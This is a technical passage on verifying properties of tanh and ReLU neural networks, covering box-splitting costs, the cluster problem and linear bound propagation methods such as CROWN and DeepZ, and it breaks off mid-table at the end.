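1. Minimise F by gradient steps from many starting points. The smallest value found is an estimate of m.
2. Take boxes of widths w, w/2 and w/4 around the lowest points, and subtract the computed lower bound on each box from the smallest sampled value there.
3. Divide each error by the next. The ratio is about 2^p, and C follows from any of the errors.

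On the two-neuron network, the upper bound has errors of 0.173, 0.092 and 0.048 on intervals of x2 that start at 0 and have widths of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Halving the width roughly halves the error, so the order is 1. Sampling can miss the true minimum, which makes the estimated margin too large and the predicted number of boxes too low. On wide boxes, saturated tanh neurons hide the trend, so the measurements should start at a width where halving the box clearly changes the bound.

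### What adaptive cutting saves

The formula gives every box the width required at the worst point. A solver that cuts only undecided boxes can leave larger boxes where the margin is larger. If m(x) is the margin at x, a box near x can be about (m(x)/C)^(1/p) wide. The number of boxes is then roughly the integral of (C/m(x))^(n/p) over the domain. For the two-neuron network, this integral is 6.8, and seven boxes are enough if the cuts can fall anywhere.

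The saving grows with the number of inputs. Suppose that the margin is 0.1 at the centre of the domain and 0.1 + r² at distance r from it, with D = 2, C = 10 and order 1 as before:

| Inputs | Equal boxes | Adaptive boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 64 trillion | 520 million |

If the margin is 0.1 everywhere, both columns are the same and adaptive cutting saves nothing.

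Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, prove a result of this form for a closely related task. Their algorithm must find the maximum of a function f to within ε and certify that accuracy. It uses only the values of f at the points it tries and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change. The number of evaluations is at most proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^n. The term max f − f(x) is the local margin, and adding ε keeps the sum from falling below ε. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The constants in both bounds depend exponentially on n, so the result describes how the number of evaluations scales but does not predict actual counts.

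A constant function is an example of the worst case. The first point tried is already a maximum, but certifying it takes about (L/ε)^n evaluations, because with fewer, a bump higher than ε could lie in a gap between the points. Nearly flat margins may be common in trained networks. For example, Wei and colleagues use a training loss that drops to zero at every sampled state where the condition holds with a small fixed margin, so that part of the loss doesn't push the margin higher.

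The integral also shows how the count grows as the smallest margin m approaches zero:

| Margin near its lowest point | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/m^n | 1/m^(n/2) |
| Grows with the square of the distance | 1/m^(n/2) | log(1/m) |
| Grows in proportion to the distance | log(1/m) | bounded |

The middle row usually applies to a smooth function with its minimum inside the domain. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gives the same classification for solvers that search for a minimum, with complexity polynomial in 1/ε at order 1 and logarithmic at order 2. The last row applies, for instance, when F is lowest at a corner of the domain and rises steadily away from it.

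### The cluster problem

When the margin reaches zero at some point, small boxes accumulate around it. Researchers in global optimisation call this the cluster problem. A branch-and-bound optimiser discards a box when the lower bound on the function over that box exceeds the best value found so far. Close to the minimiser, the function is barely above that value, so only very accurate bounds can rule a box out.

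Du and Kearfott (1994), in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, count the boxes that remain. At a distance of j boxes of width w from the minimiser, the function has risen by at least ½·λ·(j·w)², where λ is its smallest curvature near the minimiser. The optimiser discards the box if the error C·w^p is smaller than this rise, which happens when j exceeds √(2C/λ)·w^((p−2)/2). If the minimiser lies at a corner of a box, the number of boxes left is at most

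```
( 2 × floor( √(2C/λ) × w^((p−2)/2) ) + 1 )^n
```

where floor means rounding down. At order 1, this number grows without limit as the boxes shrink. At order 2, w drops out of the formula and the number stays constant. Above order 2, a single box remains once w is small enough.

Du and Kearfott tested the prediction on two functions of two variables, a simple quadratic bowl and the "six-hump camel back", which has two global minima. For order 1 they evaluated each formula directly in interval arithmetic. For order 2 they used the mean value form, which starts from the value at the centre of the box and adds a bound on the change from there. The table gives the number of boxes left at each final width:

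| Function and order | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, order 1 | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| Bowl, order 2 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Camel back, order 1 | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Camel back, order 2 | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

With two inputs, the theory predicts that the order-1 count doubles each time the width halves. The count roughly doubles at most steps in the table, and the order-2 counts hardly change.

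A constant number of boxes can still be large, and it can differ greatly between bounds of the same order. If C is 8 times λ, the formula allows 9^n boxes at order 2, which is 81 with two inputs and 531,441 with six. If C is less than half of λ, it allows only one. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) confirms that the cluster disappears completely below such a threshold.

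Optimisers can also remove the cluster by using exclusion regions. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes these as boxes around a solution that a separate test shows to contain no other solution. The solver then leaves the whole region out of the search.

### Why a Lyapunov proof leaves out the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, so even an exact bound cannot prove V > 0 on any box containing that point. If the domain is symmetric about the equilibrium, halving every side puts the equilibrium at a corner of 2^n boxes, and the solver can never discard any of them.

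The nearby boxes are also a problem. At distance r, V is roughly ½·λ·r², so at order 1 boxes there can be at most about λ·r²/(2C) wide. Halving the distance divides the permitted width by four, so the shell between r and 2r needs 2^n times as many boxes as the next shell out. At order 2, the permitted width is proportional to r, so every shell needs the same number of boxes. There are infinitely many shells, so the search never ends at either order.

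Excluding a small ball around the equilibrium makes the number of boxes finite. The ball's radius affects that number far more at order 1 than at order 2. With four inputs and λ = C = 1, the integral above gives about 790,000 boxes at order 1 for a radius of 0.1 and 12.6 million for a radius of 0.05. At order 2, halving the radius adds only about 55 boxes.

For the condition that V decreases, interval evaluation is more accurate near the equilibrium than a fixed C implies. The rate of change of V is the product of V's gradient and the system's velocity. Both are zero at the equilibrium, so the interval error shrinks along with the margin, but the box at the equilibrium still can't be discarded.

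Wei and colleagues exclude balls with radii from 0.05 to 0.5, depending on the system. They also have a physical reason to do this for the decrease condition. A persistent disturbance in their systems, such as wind, can push the state away from the equilibrium whatever the controller does. Their proof therefore guarantees that trajectories reach and stay in a small region around the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it.

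### Worst-case counts for three kinds of bound

Wei and colleagues also prove limits on the number of boxes for two of the three kinds of bound they use. All three start from the value of F at the centre of the box. The zeroth-order bound subtracts the most F can change within the box, calculated from a Lipschitz constant K. The first-order bound uses the gradient at the centre and a limit H on the second derivatives. The second-order bound uses the gradient and second derivatives at the centre and a limit on the third derivatives.

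The order in each name is one less than the convergence order, so a zeroth-order bound has convergence order 1 and a first-order bound has convergence order 2. If the longest side of the starting box is at most twice the shortest, the theorems simplify to the counts below, up to a constant factor, where vol is the volume of the starting box and δ is the tolerance.

| Bound | Convergence order | Worst-case number of boxes |
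|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | 1 | (√n · K/δ)^n · vol |
| First-order | 2 | (√n · √(H/δ))^n · vol |
| Second-order | 2 | no theorem |

In the box-count formula, the exponent of 1/δ is n for zeroth-order bounds and n/2 for first-order bounds. The factor √n comes from measuring the distance to the corners of a box. For a cube with sides of 1, four inputs, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, zeroth-order bounds need 1.6 × 10^13 boxes and first-order bounds need 1.6 × 10^7. With a δ of one millionth, which Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, the counts rise to 1.6 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^13.

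Second-order bounds do not lower the exponent further. For F(x) = x² on [−v, v], the true minimum is 0, but the second-order lower bound is −v² because the method subtracts the curvature term whatever its sign, so the error is still quadratic in the width. These bounds can reduce the constant, since they use the second derivatives at the centre instead of a global limit on them.

Better bounds take longer to compute. The leading term in the computation time per box rises by a factor of n for first-order bounds and n² for second-order ones. With four inputs, these factors are 4 and 16, much smaller than the million-fold difference in the example. In practice, the version with only zeroth-order bounds timed out on the positivity and decrease conditions of a system with four state variables.

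The theorems describe a search that stops when its upper and lower estimates of the minimum differ by at most δ. Success at that point proves only that F ≥ −δ. If F has a margin m larger than δ, the search can stop earlier with a full proof, and m replaces δ in the box counts.

The better exponent is not guaranteed for the decrease condition, because the first-order theorem requires a smooth F, and Wei and colleagues use controllers with ReLU and clipped outputs. They derive a special bound for this case, but the only information it uses about the controller is its Lipschitz constant, which leaves an error term proportional to the width of the box. The bound's worst-case convergence order is therefore 1, although its other terms are more accurate than those in a plain zeroth-order bound.

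### Cutting only the inputs

All these counts assume that the solver cuts only the network's inputs. Some encodings give every neuron its own variable and add an equation that links it to the previous layer, so a general solver receives one long list of variables. In Huang and colleagues' description of the problem that interval constraint propagation solves, each variable has a lower and an upper limit, and none is marked as an input.

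The solver may then cut neuron intervals as well as input intervals. With the widest-side rule, it may cut neuron intervals first, because the interval that enters a neuron is often much wider than any input interval. The proof can finish without these cuts, because the inputs determine the value of every neuron, and contraction narrows the neuron intervals once the input intervals are narrow. But if the solver treats all variables alike, the exponent in the worst-case number of boxes becomes the total number of variables.

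Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, compared two encodings of a tanh network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, using the same branch-and-bound solver to minimise the network's output. The full encoding had 101 variables and 99 equations, while the reduced one had only the two inputs as variables, and the solver computed everything else from them. The solver used over 190 times less processor time with the reduced encoding. Cutting each of the 101 variables in half once would give about 2.5 × 10^30 boxes, so even with the full encoding the solver must have avoided most of the possible cuts.

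In dReal, a user can get the reduced form by writing the network as one nested formula of its inputs. If the encoding needs neuron variables for other reasons, the user should set the solver to split only the inputs, unless the method deliberately splits on chosen neurons. Schweidtmann and Mitsos mention that, in the reduced form, bounds carried through a large network from the inputs alone may become weak.

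## Replacing intervals with linear bounds

Interval evaluation overestimates the output range of the two-neuron network because it reduces each hidden neuron to a pair of numbers before adding them, which loses the neuron's dependence on x2. A verifier can instead bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, such as 0.82·(x1 + x2) + 0.05, and substitute numbers only at the end. Terms in x2 with opposite signs then cancel.

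*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a toy steering network. The inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Subtracting their intervals gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 20. Subtracting their formulas instead gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

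This example is easy because both hidden values are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. When the input of a ReLU can have either sign, ReluVal, the tool built on this idea, drops the formula and continues with numeric bounds. Tanh is curved everywhere, so under the same rule every neuron would lose its formula, and the result would be interval evaluation again. Extending the idea to tanh networks requires a way to carry a linear formula through a curved function.

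### Two lines around tanh

The solution is a linear relaxation. If the value z entering a neuron lies in [l, u], the verifier finds one line above tanh and one line below it on that interval. Linear layers don't need to be relaxed because a weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so all the error comes from the gaps between the lines and the tanh curve.

DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, uses two parallel lines. With f standing for tanh or the sigmoid, they are:

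```
slope:   s = min( f'(l), f'(u) )
upper:   f(u) + s × (z - u)
lower:   f(l) + s × (z - l)
```

Tanh is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so its smallest slope on any interval is at an endpoint. Going left from u, the curve therefore falls at least as fast as the upper line and stays below it. Likewise, going right from l, the curve rises at least as fast as the lower line and stays above it.

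CROWN, the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, lets the two lines have different slopes. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, choose them by the sign of the interval:

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any point of [l, u] | chord between the endpoints |
| u ≤ 0 | chord between the endpoints | tangent at any point of [l, u] |
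| l < 0 < u | tangent that passes through the left endpoint | tangent that passes through the right endpoint |

The upper line in the last row is the tangent to the curve at a point d ≥ 0 where f'(d)·(d − l) = f(d) − f(l). This equation has no closed-form solution, but a binary search finds d quickly. If d > u, the chord lies above the curve and replaces the tangent.

Both hidden neurons of the two-neuron network have the interval [−1, 1]. The parallel lines have slope 0.420 and lie 0.342 above and below zero at z = 0. The tangent from the left endpoint touches the curve at d = 0.458 and has slope 0.816. It fits more closely at z = 0, where its height is only 0.055, but it overshoots at z = 1, where it reaches 0.871 and tanh is 0.762. DeepZ avoids this overshoot because Singh and colleagues consider only parallel pairs of lines that reproduce the neuron's exact output interval. They prove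 that their choice encloses the smallest area among those pairs.

### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time until only the inputs are left. To get an upper bound on F, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Write F as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each neuron's output by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if the weight is negative.
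3. Write each z as the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms so that every neuron in that layer has a single coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until F is bounded by a linear function of the inputs.
5. Set each input to the end of its interval that makes this function largest.

Step 2 swaps the lines for negative weights because subtracting an underestimate gives an overestimate, which keeps the upper bound valid. A lower bound on F uses the opposite line in each case.

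In the two-neuron network both output weights are +1, so both neurons get their upper line:

```
y  ≤  0.816 × (x1 + x2) + 0.055  +  0.816 × (x1 - x2) + 0.055
   =  1.632 × x1 + 0.109
```

The x2 terms have cancelled. The remaining function is largest at x1 = 0.5, where it is 0.9255 before the coefficients are rounded. The true maximum is 0.9242, so this single pass over the undivided box proves y < 1:

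| Bounds | Upper bound on y | Pieces of x2 needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.523 | 10 |
| Parallel lines | 1.103 | 4 |
| Tangent lines | 0.9255 | 1 |

Parallel lines cancel x2 as well, but their larger offsets leave the bound above 1 until x2 has been cut into quarters.

The advantage grows on the harder versions of this network. Interval evaluation could need up to a million boxes to show that the average of six copies stays below 1. Averaging the copies' linear bounds still gives 0.9255 on one box. The interval contractor made no progress on the version with six hidden neurons. Linear bounds give practically the same bound there too, because it does not matter how many neurons share the output weight.

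The x2 terms cancel because the two neurons' upper lines have the same slope. If the neurons had different intervals, the slopes would generally differ, and a small multiple of x2 would remain. For example, slopes of 0.8 and 0.7 leave 0.1·x2, which adds 0.05 to the bound.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a ReLU network with the same first layer and inputs in [−1, 1]. For the sum of the two ReLU outputs, intervals give an upper bound of 4. The linear bound is x1 + 2, which is at most 3, and the true maximum is 2. The paper's verifier, DeepPoly, keeps exactly one lower and one upper linear constraint for each neuron. The tightest convex enclosure of a ReLU has two lower lines, but keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly from layer to layer.

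The verifier first has to compute the interval [l, u] for every neuron. The common method that gives the tightest intervals treats each neuron as an output and runs the same backward substitution from it, taking the layers in order from the first. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total as order m²n³ operations, against roughly mn² for interval evaluation. The ratio is about mn, or 256 for four layers of 64 neurons, although graphics processors handle the matrix products well. Using plain intervals for the hidden neurons takes less computation, but it widens every [l, u] and therefore every gap.

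### Choosing the slopes

A tangent through the left endpoint is only one of many valid upper lines. On [−1, 1], the tangent at any point d between 0.458 and 1 lies above tanh. Each choice gives a different bound on the two-neuron network:

| Touching point d | Slope | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.458 | 0.816 | 0.9255 |
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.9242 |
| 0.7 | 0.635 | 0.9548 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 1.1032 |

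The last row is the upper line of the parallel pair. With d = 0.5 the bound is exact, because y reaches its maximum when both neurons receive 0.5, and the lines touch the curve at that value. The best d depends on the rest of the network, so a rule that uses information from only one neuron at a time cannot determine it.

alpha-CROWN searches for such values by gradient descent. The α in its name is a free slope. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, Li and colleagues give the lower line as α·z with any α from 0 to 1, and every choice is sound. The final bound is a differentiable function of these parameters, so a verifier can adjust all of them together, and can stop at any time with a valid bound. But every gradient step repeats the propagation, so twenty steps cost at least twenty times as much as one pass. That is worthwhile only if the tighter bound saves a corresponding number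 of boxes.

Without optimisation, CROWN sets the lower line's slope α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared this with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that requires both lines to have the same slope. On large ReLU image classifiers, CROWN could certify perturbations 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

Under the area rule, a smaller box in a branch-and-prune loop can get a looser bound than the box it came from. When a cut changes a neuron's interval, the neuron's lower line may switch from slope 0 to slope 1, which reduces the area at that neuron but may loosen the bounds in later layers. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, remove the problem by passing the bounds of each box on to its two halves. Each half keeps the inherited bound for a neuron or the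 output unless its own is tighter.

### How much dependence each method keeps

Keeping the inputs symbolic isn't enough in a deep network, because the values of hidden neurons are also used more than once. Suppose a tanh neuron whose input lies in [−1, 1] reaches the output along two linear paths, with weights +1 and −1. Its true contribution is zero, but interval arithmetic bounds it only to ±1.523. If the verifier moves forward through the network and stores a lower and an upper tangent line for the neuron, it uses the upper line on one path and the lower line on the other. The two lines are 0.109 apart, so that much error remains. Backward substitution adds the two weights before choosing a line, so they cancel and the neuron drops out of the bound.

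Affine arithmetic achieves the same cancellation in a single forward pass. It writes every quantity as

```
a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + ...      with each e between -1 and 1
```

The first few symbols e stand for the inputs, and each approximated neuron adds a new symbol for its unknown position between the two lines. Two paths from the same neuron share its symbol, so the neuron's error cancels when they meet. Together, these formulas describe a set of points called a zonotope, a box stretched, tilted and flattened by a linear map. In the two-neuron network, DeepZ's formulas add up to 0.84·x1 + 0.342·(e3 + e4), with the same upper bound of 1.103 as before.

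The lines bounding a neuron must be parallel in this scheme, since a single symbol can only shift the formula up or down. The two tangents are parallel on an interval centred on zero, so affine arithmetic could use them there and would also get 0.9255. DeepZ does not use them because of its condition on the neuron's output interval.

The computation a zonotope requires depends on how many symbols it has. A ReLU adds a symbol only if its input can be either positive or negative, and Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ slowed down as larger perturbations gave more neurons such inputs. A tanh neuron always adds one, so in a network with 64 tanh neurons per layer, a value entering the fourth layer has 192 symbols in addition to those for the inputs.

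DPNeurifyFV, the verifier of Kern and colleagues, takes an intermediate approach. It also makes one forward pass, but for each selected neuron it stores the two bounding lines, which do not have to be parallel, and introduces a fresh variable for the neuron's output. Later layers treat this variable like an input, so its terms can cancel. The verifier replaces the variable with the stored lines when it needs numerical bounds.

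Too many fresh variables loosen the bounds, because each one replaces its neuron's dependence on the inputs, and terms in those inputs can then no longer cancel. If every neuron in a layer gets one, the running formulas lose all earlier dependence. Kern and colleagues therefore cap the share of neurons in each layer that may receive fresh variables. They give them first to neurons with wide intervals, where using both lines at once would add the most overestimation. Their networks use ReLU, so the only candidates are neurons whose input can have either sign. In a tanh network every neuron would be a candidate, so the cap would matter more.

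They tested the tool on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The tool had 60 seconds to decide each of 180 properties. With at most 20 fresh variables, it decided 178 of them in a total of 53 seconds. Without fresh variables, it decided 169 and took 1,391 seconds. Switching off each of the other optimisations they tested made less difference.

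| Method | Dependence it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | one cheap forward pass |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | on the inputs, until a ReLU's sign is uncertain | one forward pass with a coefficient for each input |
| Affine arithmetic, DeepZ | on the inputs and on every neuron's error, with parallel lines only | one forward pass, with a new symbol for each tanh neuron |
| Fresh variables, DPNeurifyFV | on the inputs and on selected neurons | one forward pass with a few extra coefficients |
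| CROWN | on the inputs and on every neuron, with any slopes | a backward pass for every layer |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | the same, with lines fitted to the claim | a full set of passes for every gradient step |

All of these methods use floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error in even the last digit of a bound can invalidate a proof. DeepZ accounts for this by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding outwards. DeepPoly is also sound under floating-point arithmetic, but the DeepZ paper notes that Fast-Lin is not. Anyone who wants a proof as strict as dReal's should check how a tool handles rounding, or at least require a margin far larger than the rounding error.

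### Polynomials instead of lines

A polynomial can follow tanh more closely than a line can. A Taylor model stores each neuron as a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval for the remainder. For degree k, the remainder shrinks like the box width to the power k + 1, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with k. With six inputs, a linear function has 7 coefficients and a cubic polynomial has 84, and the verifier must store and multiply these for every neuron.

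The polynomial also has to be bounded over the box, and evaluating it in interval arithmetic would reintroduce the dependency problem. One way to avoid this is to rewrite the polynomial in Bernstein form, where the smallest and largest coefficients bound its range over the box. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of six inputs has 4,096 Bernstein coefficients, so the method suits problems with few inputs.

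Zhang and colleagues also allow quadratic bounds in CROWN. For a network with one hidden layer, the resulting bound is a quadratic function of the inputs, and maximising a general quadratic function over a box is hard. They keep the problem convex by making only one of each neuron's two bounds quadratic and keeping the other linear. Linear bounds remain the usual choice because finding their extreme value in step 5 takes almost no time.

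### Where linear bounds stay loose

The gap between two lines around a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the interval's width. On a short interval of width w on one side of zero, a chord and a tangent at the midpoint are at most about 0.1·w² apart, and the parallel lines about 0.4·w². This gives the bounds a convergence order of 2. On the two-neuron network, with x1 at its full width and parallel lines for the linear bound, the errors are:

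| Piece of x2 | Interval error | Linear error |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | 0.173 | 0.0239 |
| [0, 0.125] | 0.092 | 0.0059 |
| [0, 0.0625] | 0.048 | 0.0015 |

Each halving divides the linear error by about four, against about two for intervals.

Depth still causes trouble, because each layer adds new gaps and passes on the old ones. The 64-neuron Hadamard network, in which each second matrix undoes the one before it, shows both effects. The table gives the radius of every neuron's interval after each layer:

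| Input radius | Bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Intervals | 0.080 | 0.564 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | Parallel lines | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | Tangent lines | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | Intervals | 0.664 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | Parallel lines | 0.664 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | Tangent lines | 0.664 | 0.331 | 0.625 | 0.466 |

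With an input radius of 0.01, linear bounds remove the wrapping effect almost completely, because they take absolute values only after multiplying the matrices. With a radius of 0.1, parallel lines fail by the third layer. Tangent lines still work, but the true outputs after four layers stay within 0.15, so the tangent-line bound is at least three times too wide. Nearly all of this excess comes from the offsets. In the second layer, the offsets of 64 tangents add 0.256 to each neuron's radius, while the inputs contribute 0.087.

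The bounds are even worse on wide boxes. If a neuron's interval is [−10, 10], the slope of tanh at either end is practically zero, so the parallel lines are horizontal at −1 and 1. They enclose the neuron as well as an interval does, but keep no dependence on its input. Even on [−3, 3] the slope of the parallel lines is below 0.01. The tangents on [−10, 10] keep some dependence, with a slope of 0.166, but the upper one reaches 2.31 at 10, although tanh never exceeds 1. Linear bounds on such a neuron can be looser than interval bounds, so a careful implementation computes both and keeps the better one. The quadratic law in the box-count formula applies only after cutting has brought most neurons out of saturation.

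In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a handwritten-digit classifier with layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified changes of up to 0.0258 per pixel for the ReLU version and 0.0118 for the tanh version. On a larger network for colour photographs, the largest certified change was again about half as large for the tanh version. The ReLU and tanh versions were trained separately, so part of the difference may come from the networks themselves. The tanh versions took 20 to 30% longer to bound.

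### Products and gradients

A Lyapunov function V decreases where the dot product of its gradient and the system's velocity is negative, and both vectors vary over the box. If V is a tanh network, the gradient itself also contains products, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), a bell-shaped function that needs its own upper and lower bounding lines.

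A product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the verifier has to make it linear again. The standard tool is the McCormick relaxation. For x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], it gives two lower and two upper bounds:

```
x·y  ≥  ly·x + lx·y - lx·ly          x·y  ≤  ly·x + ux·y - ux·ly
x·y  ≥  uy·x + ux·y - ux·uy          x·y  ≤  uy·x + lx·y - lx·uy
```

The first bound follows from (x − lx)·(y − ly) ≥ 0, and the others follow from the same argument at the other corners. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the verifier can optimise the weight too.

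The error of the first bound is (x − lx)·(y − ly), so it can reach the product of the two widths. Averaging the two lower bounds halves this worst case. If z is in [−1, 1], the factor 1 − tanh²(z) lies in [0.42, 1], and for its product with a speed in [−1, 1], the error of the averaged bound can still be 0.58. The convergence order remains 2 because the error shrinks with the product of the two widths.

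*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* builds linear bounds on the whole gradient this way. The method starts with the derivative of the last layer and multiplies by the derivative of one earlier layer at a time. After each multiplication, it applies the McCormick relaxation and rewrites the result in terms of the earlier layer's values. Li and colleagues also bound the gradient, but they extend the network's computation graph with nodes that compute it. The verifier then bounds the extended graph as it would any other function, using McCormick relaxations at the multiplication nodes.

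Every multiplication adds a gap, and for a V with two hidden layers of 50 tanh neurons, the gradient contains at least 50 products of varying quantities. Each state variable adds one more. Bounding the derivatives also requires intervals for all the neurons, so any looseness in the network's own bounds enters twice. A verifier may therefore prove V > 0 on fairly large boxes but need much smaller ones for the decrease condition.

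### The convex barrier

Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit, because the tightest convex set around a single ReLU whose input can be positive or negative is a triangle, and every choice of lines encloses that triangle. Salman and colleagues called this a convex relaxation barrier in 2019. No method that relaxes each neuron separately can give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev recount in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024).

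Baader, Müller and colleagues then asked whether a network could be designed to avoid the barrier. For functions of two inputs, this is often impossible. They showed that the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2). For the natural network, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [0, 1], the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1.

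The barrier does not affect the two-neuron tanh network at its maximum. Both neurons receive 0.5 there, where tanh coincides with the upper edge of its tightest convex enclosure, so the optimised tangent gave an exact bound.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons together, so they can rule out combinations of values that never occur. For the max network, adding one constraint that ties the ReLU's output to x2 lowers the bound from 1.5 to exactly 1. But Mao and colleagues prove that even these relaxations cannot be exact for every network. In their example, two inputs in [−1, 1] pass through a layer whose outputs u1 and u2 can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The next layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for all values of u1 and u2 that occur. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0. A relaxation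 that handles one layer at a time therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it bounds together. Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't remove the barrier either. A relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% fails on some networks, because adding layers that copy their input can put the network's two critical parts too far apart to be relaxed together. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. A relaxation over all layers at once would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

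For ReLU networks, cutting the input region into pieces restores exact bounds if each piece is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and remains one after every layer. The best layer-by-layer relaxation is then exact on each piece. Mao and colleagues prove that, when pieces are made by splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input, a search with this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than one that relaxes neurons separately. In one example it needs exponentially fewer. However, the stronger relaxation takes much longer to compute for each piece.

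Splitting the input box finitely many times does not give exact bounds for tanh networks, because even a tiny box usually has a curved image. But a proof only needs the error to be smaller than the margin, and bounding each neuron with one pair of lines achieves that when the pieces are small enough.

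## Shrinking boxes with linear constraints

A linear bound that fails to settle a whole box often settles part of it, and a solver can remove that part before splitting the rest. Linear constraints can also shrink boxes that interval contraction leaves unchanged.

The equations x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, with both variables in [−1, 1], have only the solution (0, 0). An interval contractor solves the first equation for x1 and gets −x2, which lies in [−1, 1], so the box doesn't shrink. The other three rearrangements don't shrink it either, and repeating them doesn't help, because each step uses only one equation. A linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, uses both equations together. The minimum and maximum of x1 are both 0, and so are those of x2, so four linear programs shrink the box to the solution.

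Adding the two equations gives 2·x1 = 0, but interval contraction never adds them. Bound propagation does form such sums because it collects terms before substituting numbers.

### Cutting a box with one inequality

Suppose the solver is looking for a point where y ≥ t, and bound propagation has given a linear upper bound on y. Every counterexample must then make that linear bound at least t. This condition has the form a·x + c ≤ 0, where a is a vector with one coefficient for each input. For input i, moving all the other terms to the right gives:

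```
a_i × x_i  ≤  -c - (sum of a_j × x_j over all j ≠ i)
           ≤  -c - (sum of a_j × mid_j - |a_j| × r_j over all j ≠ i)
```

Here mid_j is the centre of input j's interval and r_j is its radius. The second line holds because a_j·x_j is at least a_j·mid_j − |a_j|·r_j on the box. Dividing by a_i gives a new upper limit for x_i if a_i is positive and a new lower limit if a_i is negative. If a_i is zero, the inequality has no effect on x_i.

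For example, let both inputs lie in [−0.5, 0.5] and require 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. The second term is at most 0.5, so x1 is at least 0.35. The first term is at most 1, so x2 is at least 0.2. The remaining box has 4.5% of the original area.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves that these formulas give the smallest box around all the points that satisfy the inequality. The computation takes a number of steps proportional to n and needs no linear program. An interval contractor given the same inequality would shrink the box just as far, because each variable occurs only once in the inequality. The improvement therefore comes from the inequality itself, in which bound propagation has already cancelled terms. Applying the formulas to several inequalities one at a time can still miss what they imply together, as in the opening example.

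### A false claim about the two-neuron network

The claim that y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2) stays below 0.9 on the box is false, because the maximum of y there is 0.924. The solver searches for points with y ≥ 0.9. The tangent lines from the previous section give y ≤ 1.6324·x1 + 0.1092, so a counterexample needs x1 ≥ 0.484. This bound does not depend on x2, so x2 keeps its full range.

Interval contraction handles one neuron at a time. Each neuron contributes at most 0.762, so the other must contribute at least 0.138. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must therefore be above 0.139, which limits x2 to ±0.361. A second pass narrows x2 to ±0.294, and further passes approach limits of ±0.184 for x2 and a lower bound of 0.132 for x1.

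| Method | x1 at least | x2 within | Share of the box left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval contraction, repeated | 0.132 | ±0.184 | 13.5% |
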